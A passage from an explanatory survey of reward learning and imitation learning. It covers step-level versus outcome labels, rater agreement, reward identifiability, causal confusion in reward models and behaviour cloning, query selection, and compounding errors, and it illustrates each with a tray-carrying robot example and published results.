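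The two reward models in this comparison also had very different amounts of training data. The step labels covered only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome labels covered 96 solutions for each of about 7,000 problems, and the step-trained model started from the outcome-trained one. Outcome labels did worse when used to train the policy directly. A model that never imitated human solutions, and learned only from whether its final answers were right, used faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer.

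Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems, using models built on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these labels picked correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems and beat the outcome-trained model however many solutions they had to choose from. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. However, the outcome-trained model's training set had about ten times as many solutions, while the step-trained model's had solutions chosen because they were wrong but convincing.

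A second experiment used smaller models to make a fairer comparison. The reward models all trained on the same solutions, which the large step-trained model labelled in place of people. It labelled steps only up to the first mistake, so step labels and whole-solution labels gave the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels added only the mistake's location. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. This is the best evidence in these studies that knowing the location of the first mistake helps, though human labels may be less consistent than the model's.

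The two studies are compatible. Lightman and colleagues note that in their data, a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made. Step labels were about 2.6 times as efficient when the solutions to label were chosen for being wrong but convincing rather than at random. However, Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models select finished solutions. They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, which might have exposed errors in the reward models that selection did not.

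### Experiments on agents that use tools

Someone solving a math problem can go back and correct a line, but an agent that deletes a file may not be able to restore it. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on questions that require several tools, such as web search, a calculator and stock price lookup. The benchmark has 485 questions and 1,731 step labels. Annotators corrected each faulty step they found and let the model continue from there, so one early mistake did not spoil the rest of the run.

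Reward models trained on step labels picked a correct run more often than those trained on outcome labels. Their accuracy was 19% higher for runs by a base model and 11% higher for runs by a model already trained on the task. This supports training on step labels. But a language model produced the training labels, as in the smaller mathematics experiment, so the result doesn't show that human labels would be worth their cost.

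*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an outcome label can be about individual steps. It contains 1,000 runs by five language models on four existing benchmarks, and people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful.

| Benchmark | Helpful steps in failed runs | Harmful steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
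| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (long customer conversations) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

An algorithm that labeled every step of a failed run as harmful would mislabel nearly two-thirds of the steps on BFCL. The figures for failed runs might have been even higher if annotators had not also marked later steps as harmful when they depended on an earlier mistake.

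However, the share of correct steps is a poor score for an agent. The smallest model succeeded least often but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes. Fan and colleagues also report that combining step scores with outcome scores helped select better runs, which suggests that the two contain different information. A team that can already check outcomes should therefore add step labels to those checks rather than replace them.

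### Can people identify the faulty step?

Raters first have to agree on what counts as the faulty step. Suppose the tray robot turns too sharply at step 40, the tray tilts at step 45 and a cup falls at step 60. The turn was the first mistake, the cup might still have been saved at step 50, and the damage happened at step 60. Raters may therefore disagree about which step to mark even if they all understand what happened.

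Clear instructions help raters agree on where a solution went wrong. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark the first step that was wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. After quality checks, two raters agreed on that step 92% of the time. But only 21 of 91 applicants had passed the qualification test, and the team discarded the work of four of those 21 because they often disagreed with other raters. The discarded work made up 21% of the data. The team also measured agreement on the same problems it had used to exclude raters, which slightly inflates the 92% figure.

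Agreement was much weaker on solutions with the right answer, where raters had to decide whether every step was correct. They gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but most of these solutions were fine, so two raters who usually said "correct" would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.92 for locating the first mistake in the training data. For the model with the fewest reasoning errors, at least one rater faulted 6.8% of the solutions, but the two raters never faulted the same one.

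Lightman and colleagues screened their raters too, admitting only those who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They also gave raters the correct final answer. They left about a quarter of the 1.09 million labels out of training because those labels came from quality checks or from steps a rater couldn't complete.

For agents, Fan and colleagues report that two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77. The experts had computing degrees and at least a year's experience with language models. Because pilot studies had found too much disagreement on complex tasks, each expert also saw the official solution and labels from three language models. Seeing the same suggestions may have made the experts agree more. But they did not simply copy the suggestions, since the final labels matched those of any one model only 67% to 72% of the time.

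These agreement figures don't show whether judging success is easier than finding the faulty step, because neither study measured both on the same runs. Reviewers can also disagree about success, and AgentHorizon's could not settle whether 327 recordings had succeeded.

The runs in Fan and colleagues' benchmark were also short. Even the group with the longest runs, the failed customer conversations, averaged 16 agent steps, while half of AgentHorizon's items have at least 121. A team with runs that long could ask two raters to mark the first clear mistake in 50 failed runs, without showing them a model's suggestions, and count how often their marks fall within a few steps of each other. If the marks are rarely that close, checks at natural stopping points, such as after the robot passes the door, would give the learner more reliable labels than a search for the exact step.

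## Working out what the person wanted

Even honest answers and skilful demonstrations usually fit more than one aim. Suppose the owner of the tray robot always prefers runs along the wall to runs across the middle of the room. She may want to protect the rug, or to keep the robot away from the guests, who are standing on it. Both aims fit all her answers, and a wrong guess becomes apparent only when the guests move. Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited comparisons or demonstrations. The rest arises because the recordings leave out the cases that would settle the question.

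### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

Simple arithmetic produces one large family of indistinguishable rewards. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step from s to the next situation s′:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In a run through the situations s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_H, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The added terms therefore sum to

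$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, two runs with the same start and end gain the same amount, so the difference between their returns stays the same. The chance that a person prefers one to the other also stays the same.

Suppose the hallway between the kitchen and the table has a potential of 200 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The robot earns 200 when it enters the hallway and loses 200 when it leaves, so the careful run still returns 80 and the hurried run 70. No comparison of completed deliveries can reveal the extra reward. A comparison of clips can, if one clip ends in the hallway and the other stays in the kitchen. (The advantage scores that a reward model may learn from regret-based choices belong to the same family, with V\* as the potential.)

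The error does no harm if every run ends at the table, because it shifts the returns of all policies equally. But if a run can also end because time runs out, the robot can wait in the hallway and keep most of the 200, which is more than it would earn for a careful delivery. The standard definition excludes this case by requiring a potential of zero wherever a task can end, but a fitted reward model may not meet that requirement. Raters should therefore compare some unfinished runs too.

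### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data cannot determine about a person's reward function. They assume a finite environment, unlimited data, and people who behave exactly as the learning algorithm assumes.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
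|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential-based terms with the same potential at every start; rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the reward and, in some environments, more; rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least the scale, plus everything listed for noisy comparisons of complete runs |
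| Demonstrations by an expert who errs at random, less often when errors cost more | Potential-based terms; how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes; rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the situations the expert visits |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about what a rater wants than error-free ones, because how often the rater picks each option shows how strongly they prefer it. With β = 10, a rater who loses 20 points per spilled cup picks the careful tray run 73% of the time, and one who loses 30 picks it 88% of the time. A rater who never errs picks it every time in both cases. This advantage depends on people making errors at exactly the rates the formula predicts, and on a team asking often enough to measure the percentages.

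The missing scale matters when outcomes involve luck, as with the hurried policy that occasionally drops the tray. Even error-free comparisons can't show whether the penalty for a drop is small enough to make hurrying worthwhile.

For most other kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues prove that the leftover ambiguity is harmless if training finds an optimal policy and the agent then works in the environment it was trained in. But training often stops at an imperfect policy, and a team may train the agent in a simulator that differs from the real kitchen.

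Rewards learned from demonstrations transfer especially badly to new environments. Suppose that crossing the rug makes the tray wobble half of the time. A reward of −4 for a wobble and 0 for a smooth crossing averages −2, and so does +6 for a wobble and −10 for a smooth crossing. An expert chooses only whether to cross, so demonstrations can't distinguish these two rewards. On a thicker rug that always causes a wobble, the first gives −4 for crossing and the second gives +6. In general, if a new environment changes the odds of an action's outcomes, a reward function fitted to demonstrations from the old one could give that action any average reward in the new one. This holds only if rewards depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the action.

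Comparisons avoid this problem, because the rater sees whether the tray wobbled. They still don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen in the original environment.

### Aims and errors of reasoning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised in 2000 that demonstrations don't single out one reward, since a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. Practical methods that exclude such useless answers usually assume that the demonstrator acts well, or nearly so. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption.

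They describe a person as a pair: a reward R, and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward there is a planner that connects them, since a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Someone who carries the tray slowly through the door might therefore have any of these aims:

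| Aim | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Protect the cups | Plans well |
| None (the reward is always zero) | Makes these movements whatever the aim |
| Make exactly these movements, each worth 1 point | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Break the cups | Always picks the action that serves the aim worst |

Watching the person in more rooms doesn't help, because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour. Whatever an agent does based on this evidence, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

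When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this rule favours the wrong answers. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The second and third explanations in the table need only that description and a few more lines of code, so they are nearly as short as an explanation can be. The fourth is about as long as the first, since it only reverses the first's aim and reasoning.

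A realistic account of a person would be longer, because it would have to state how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example that an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the short explanations, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue that every realistic account is longer, but present this as a conjecture.

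One reply is that we can make assumptions about how people choose. If we assume they choose better actions more often than worse ones, we can rule out the explanation that the person wants broken cups and always fails to break them. Under the usual precise version of this assumption, demonstrations determine the reward to the extent shown in the table of Skalse and colleagues' results. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this reply. They hope that minimal assumptions will be enough, and they point out that people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. But they claim that such assumptions must come from something other than the observed behaviour.

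Modeling people's errors as random can still mislead an algorithm if people repeat the same mistake. Suppose the joystick responds slowly near the kitchen door, so operators pause there in 19 runs out of 20 although the pause gains them nothing. With β = 10, the algorithm would estimate that pausing is worth 10 × ln 19, or about 29 points, more than not pausing. That is more weight than it gives to a spilled cup, and further recordings would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

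A team that has identified a bias can correct for it by modelling it directly. Another approach is to learn the planner from data, starting from the assumption that errors are random and adjusting it to fit systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising.

A team can test its assumptions by giving operators a known aim, such as a bonus for each delivery and a fine for each spill, and checking whether the algorithm recovers those amounts from their demonstrations. Failure would show that the assumptions are wrong for these operators and this equipment. Success would be weaker evidence, because people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own aims.

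### Reward models that rely on the wrong cue

Suppose that the slow tray runs in the recordings are also the ones without spills. A reward for slowness then agrees with every comparison. It also passes a test on held-out comparisons, because those came from the same kind of runs. The error appears only when training could produce a fast, steady gait, which the reward model scores below a very slow one.

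*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure in three simulated tasks. A jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and another robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Software used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons per task. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained one policy on that model and another on the true reward.

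| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse policy the higher score. Reinforcement learning had found behaviour that the reward model rated highly, so the fault was in the reward model.

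The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. Spinning made the arm move much faster than in any of the training runs, and the bonus grew until it outweighed the penalty for missing the target.

In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is −5 when it is 5 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +20 behind the head. A reward that rises with this number ranks all approaches from the front correctly. But it is also higher behind the head than at the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon behind the head.

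More comparisons may not help if they come from the same runs. The 52,326 comparisons exactly match the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, which suggests that they described a fairly small set of behaviours. Tien and colleagues also tried larger reward models, which did not reliably produce better policies.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped the reaching arm a great deal. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the task requires. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger model solved the problem. Performance rose sharply only when the team added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

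When the simulated raters made various errors, such as picking the wrong run a tenth of the time, the trained policies became much worse, but accuracy on new comparisons, the usual test, stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that had less training data and 98.5% accuracy.

Training can suffer even more when the reward model lacks information that the rater has. In one version of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4.0% when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

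A correct reward doesn't fully protect an agent from misleading cues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always on the right during training. Agents rewarded for getting the coin can learn to run right instead. Checking the reward model would not reveal this error, so the team also has to watch the policy in levels where the coin is elsewhere.

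### Imitation and the brake light

Behaviour cloning has no reward model, but its policies can rely on misleading cues in the same way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives, it never starts to brake, because the light only comes on once the car is braking.

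Training doesn't correct this because the rule "brake if the light is on" is almost always right. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the driver brakes for two seconds in a minute of driving, and the light follows the brake by one picture. The rule is then wrong in only two of the 1,800 pictures, one when braking starts and one when it ends. The first mistake comes when the car should have reacted to a pedestrian.

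De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance, or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the others but played worse.

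De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment, in a realistic video game, that had the same result. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's driving more accurately than one without it. But when the policies drove the car, the one without the recent path went 86% farther, with 1.3 human interventions rather than 2.9 and 3.4 collisions rather than 6.5. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

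Policies that are given the recent past often go wrong because people tend to continue what they are doing. A policy that can work out its previous action learns to repeat it, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Designers could withhold the history, but it can also contain facts that the task requires, such as whether the robot has already left a cup at the first table.

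### Demonstrators who know more than the agent

A different problem arises when the demonstrator acts on information the agent never receives. Suppose an operator hears by phone which of two tables ordered the tray, but the robot's recordings contain only pictures and movements. The operator always picks the correct table, which is the left one for half of the deliveries and the right one for the rest.

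A policy trained to continue these recordings begins with a guess, since nothing it observes identifies the table. Suppose it turns left. In the recordings, every run that turned left was a delivery to the left table, so the policy now treats the order as known:

$$P(\text{left table ordered} \mid \text{operator turned left}) = 1$$

But the robot's own turn was random, so the correct probability is still one half. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls it a delusion when an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. A robot with this delusion would have no reason to ask the guests or look for an empty place setting.

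*Shaking the foundations* addresses this by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. The robot then doesn't take its own left turn as evidence of which table ordered, but it does learn from what happens next. If the guests at the left table wave it away, it should conclude that the other table ordered. The robot doesn't learn this from ordinary recordings, partly because an operator who always knows the right table never meets guests who wave the tray away. The training signal has to include what the expert would have done in the agent's place, which requires a teacher who can respond to the situations the agent gets into.

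Removing the difference in information is often easier. The team could give the robot the order, or seat the operator in another room with only the robot's camera picture and no telephone. The second option also produces demonstrations of finding out which table ordered. This kind of delusion can't occur if the demonstrator has no relevant hidden information, and *Shaking the foundations* suggests that it has little effect on many practical tasks.

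### Tests in altered settings

A reward model that relies on a misleading cue can still be accurate on similar recordings, so a test needs recordings in which the cue no longer matches the aim. For the tray robot, someone could steer a few fast runs without a spill and a few slow runs with one. A reward for slowness would rank every such pair wrongly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting a stated reason with each choice, and tests reward models in this way by swapping the colours of large and small objects. Such tests need only a few recordings, but someone has to suspect a particular cue before they can design one.

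Tien and colleagues used a check that doesn't require a prior guess about what is wrong. After a policy is trained, the reward model scores its runs and some known good runs. If the policy behaves badly but scores higher than the good runs, the reward model is wrong. If the good runs score higher, reinforcement learning has failed to find them. Demonstrations can serve as the good runs when there is no policy trained on the true reward.

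Tien and colleagues also examined which inputs raised the reward model's score, and so found the bonus for speed. An automatic remedy was less successful. When they penalised the policy for leaving the range of behaviour in the training data, the policy exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse.

To test a doubtful input in behaviour cloning, a team can train the policy with and without it and let both policies act. De Haan and colleagues extended this by training one network that could use any subset of its inputs, then searching for the subset that worked best. Ten inputs give 1,024 subsets, so the tests have to be chosen carefully. In one version of the search, researchers consult an expert about the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions. In the other, they let the policies act and compare the returns, which requires a way to measure success. Both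 versions need inputs that are separate quantities, such as speed and position, and a camera image isn't divided that way.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that decides which inputs to hide by varying how each demonstration starts, without questioning the expert or using returns. For example, if half of the drives began with the brake light already on and the driver did not brake, the light would no longer predict braking at the start. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influenced the demonstrator. It was applied to two simple control systems, so it is unclear how well it would work on ordinary robot recordings.

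### Questions that separate rival rewards

A team can also avoid the problem by collecting data that distinguish the likely aims, which sometimes requires a different room. If the only rug in a kitchen lies in its only narrow passage, no comparison of runs there can show whether the owner dislikes rugs or narrow passages. More generally, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that if a second environment allows differences between runs that the first does not, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

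Larian and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that first picks the environments that rule out the largest number of wrong rewards, then picks the feedback to give in each. They tested it on two simple grid games with 50 layouts each, ten of which they kept for the final test. Agents taught this way performed perfectly or almost perfectly on the new layouts, while agents given the same amount of random feedback did worse. However, the teacher in these tests was software that knew the true reward. A real team could use the same principle to choose varied rooms, but it couldn't calculate the best set in advance.

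*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need to know the answer. Like Zhou and Biyik's method, it keeps a range of possible rewards and picks the question that should narrow the range the most. Each reward is a different weighting of listed features, such as path length and distance travelled on grass. To find routes worth comparing, the method draws several very different weightings and works out the best route under each. It also searches for a setting that makes the question more informative, for example by changing a stretch of road from grass to asphalt in the simulation.

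The team tested this on 25 people, who answered six questions per task under each method. The team told them what to prefer so that it could compare the learned reward with a known one. The table shows the median correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | *CRED* | Random routes in random settings | Routes based on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a cup without passing over electronics | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
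| Deliver food without crossing asphalt | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other advantages over the two alternatives were. Participants also found the questions easier to answer, and an informative question is of little use if people can't judge it. Six questions is far fewer than the earlier budgets, but the participants were following a simple instruction, and the study measured how well the weights matched rather than how well a trained robot behaved.

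*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations and concentrates its questions on what they failed to teach. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop in every run but pay little attention to its distance from other people. An existing method sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and assumes that the ones that don't matter have almost no weight. It discards what it learned about the badly taught features and focuses its questions on them. It can also tell the person which feature to attend to.

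In simulation, this method recovered on average 13.0% more reward than standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested it on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Discarding the badly taught information and telling people what to attend to each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. All these differences were statistically significant, but the researchers had supplied the correct sorting of features. In simulation, when the robot wrongly decided that a feature had been taught badly, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

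Directing people's attention to one feature also has a drawback. If every answer concerns only the distance to other people, the robot never learns how much that distance matters compared with the laptop. In the simulations with one badly taught feature, this eventually made the learned reward worse as people answered more questions. One participant said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they have not tested when to do so.

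All three methods choose weights for a list of features, so they can't discover an aim the list leaves out. In the feeding task, if the only feature were the spoon's position from front to back, no question could teach the robot to stop at the mouth.

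## Copying demonstrations and letting the agent act alone

Teams usually test a cloned policy by measuring how often it predicts the demonstrator's next action in recordings left out of training. A policy can score 99.9% on this test and still fail when it acts alone. Each prediction in the test starts from a situation that a competent demonstrator's actions led to, while an agent acting alone has to continue from the results of its own actions.

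The tray robot might turn slightly too far at the kitchen door. No recording shows how to correct the turn, so the first mistake makes others more likely, a problem called compounding error. Misleading cues like the brake light can make it worse, but even a policy that relies on the right inputs makes some errors.

### How errors add up

Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step of a 100-step run. If an error spoils only the step where it happens, the average run has 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 spoiled steps. If an error also spoils every later step, then step t goes wrong whenever the policy has made at least one error by that point. The average number of spoiled steps is then

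$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this damage. Let ε be the policy's average error rate per step in the situations that the demonstrator visits, and suppose that no step can cost more than 1. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would do, so it stays in familiar situations and the measured error rate applies.
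2. The chance that a run contains any error is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Hε.
3. A run with an error costs at most H more than the demonstrator's, because it has only H steps to spoil.
4. The average extra cost is therefore at most Hε × H, or H²ε.

For the 100-step run, this gives a limit of 10 spoiled steps. The limit is higher than 4.9 because it covers the case where errors come at the worst time. A policy that has a 10% chance of an error at the first step and never errs afterwards also has an average error rate of 0.1%, but it spoils one run in ten from the start, which averages 10 steps per run.

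| Steps in the run | Isolated errors | Each error spoils the rest | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Real tasks usually fall somewhere between the second and third columns. A robot carrying a tray to a table can often recover if it drifts a centimetre off its path, but not if it drops the tray.

### Asking about the agent's own situations

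The obvious remedy is to find out what the demonstrator would do in the situations that the agent gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the team trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the demonstrator states the right action for every situation it reaches.
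3. The team adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
4. After repeating the second and third stages many times, the team keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

Early policies make many mistakes and reach situations that later policies will avoid, so the demonstrator can control some of the steps in the first few rounds. However, Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, which drops this help after the first round, often works best.

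Their guarantee depends on how costly one mistake is if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Call the largest such cost u. A policy that errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most

$$uH\varepsilon$$

If the operator can correct any wrong turn with three extra steps, then u = 3, and an error rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.3 steps to a run of 100. The situations the agent reaches may be harder to handle than the demonstrator's, but the error rate would have to rise above 3.3% before this limit exceeded the earlier limit of 10. If a mistake can cause a dropped tray, however, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before.

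DAgger requires a lot of work from the demonstrator. Twenty rounds of ten 100-step runs require 20,000 answers. A program can easily provide them, as the planner did when Ross and colleagues used DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros. A person has to say how far to push the joystick while the robot does something else. People normally steer by watching how the machine responds, so their answers may be less accurate than their steering. Unless the team has a simulator, the half-trained robot also has to make its mistakes with real cups. Letting the person take over during a run avoids some of these problems, but it gives the learner a different kind of information.

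### Does a longer task have to be harder to copy?

Ross and Bagnell's limit takes the error rate per step as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how small that rate becomes when the demonstrations are longer. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 10% of 100-step runs contain an error, and about 63% of 1,000-step runs would if the rate stayed the same. But a 1,000-step demonstration also contains ten times as many examples as a 100-step one. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the extra examples lower the error rate per step enough to keep the share of runs with an error roughly constant as the task gets longer.

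For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ,

$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{policy}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where J is the average return, returns lie between 0 and R, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. H does not appear. Suppose the task is pass or fail, so R = 1, and the team chooses among a million candidate policies using 1,000 demonstrations. With 95% probability, the policy's success rate is then at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. (A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the figure only illustrates the formula.)

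The result has four conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, the usual choice when actions come from a fixed list. One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural policies do, because separate parameters for each step would make the number of candidates grow with H. The total return must also stay within a fixed range. If the agent can earn a point at each step, R equals H and the possible loss of return grows in proportion to the task's length.

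Foster and colleagues also prove that in this last case, no method can improve on the growth with H for every set of candidate policies, even if it can question the demonstrator during training. DAgger therefore has no general advantage under their conditions. It can still help when each step has its own parameters, and perhaps when no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, which is a common problem in practice.

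A demonstrator who acts differently each time in the same situation is harder to copy. The loss may then shrink only in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it would take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues copied a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk and another that played the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of the task and scaled the rewards so that the maximum stayed the same. Longer tasks were no harder to copy, and results on BeamRider improved slightly as the task got longer.

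### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much worse result for systems in which actions are quantities such as a force or a joint angle. Their examples look easy to control because the demonstrator's actions change smoothly with the situation and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially. Yet if the learned policy is also smooth and picks one action per situation, its error when acting can be exponentially larger than its error on the recordings. Adding random noise to its actions doesn't help if the noise has the same distribution in every situation.

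An error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% at each step reaches about 12 millimetres after 50 steps and 1.4 metres after 100. Doubling the run from 50 to 100 steps therefore multiplies the error by more than 100, whereas doubling the run in the earlier example, with its 0.1% error rate, could at most quadruple the damage.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy either demonstrator. Any simple policy that copies well on the recordings therefore makes one of the systems unstable. This holds for any training algorithm, including behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning that gets no further experience of the environment.

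Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable by itself, like a broom balanced on a fingertip, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for every kind of policy trained only on demonstrations.

This result and Foster and colleagues' can both be true because they count errors differently. An agent choosing between "left" and "right" can match the demonstrator exactly for a whole run, but one setting a joint to an angle will almost never match to the last decimal place. Foster and colleagues count a run with any mismatch as a run with an error, so their limit becomes too loose to be useful for actions like setting joint angles.

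| Result | Main conditions | How fast the loss can grow with H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate per step | With H² |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Fixed error rate in the agent's own situations; cheap recovery from mistakes | With H |
| Foster and colleagues | A candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly; shared parameters; total return in a fixed range | Not at all |
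| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; simple, smooth policy | Exponentially |

Foster and colleagues' findings are more reassuring for engineers whose agents act through buttons, menu choices or text than for those whose agents control forces. However, the exponential result shows only that some systems are this difficult, not that most robots are. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its performance did not get worse as trajectories got longer.

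### Predicting several actions and adding noise

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before observing the situation again. Engineers have given several reasons for this, such as allowing more time for computation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give another in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In a stable system, small deviations die away unless something sustains them. A slightly wrong policy can sustain them by reacting at every step, and reacting less often gives the system time to settle.

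In a simplified example, suppose each reaction by the policy increases the robot's deviation by 10%, while each step without a reaction reduces it by 10%. A policy that reacts at every step makes the deviation grow without limit. If it reacts once and then completes the rest of an eight-step chunk, the deviation changes by a factor of

$$1.1 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.53$$

and so roughly halves with every chunk.

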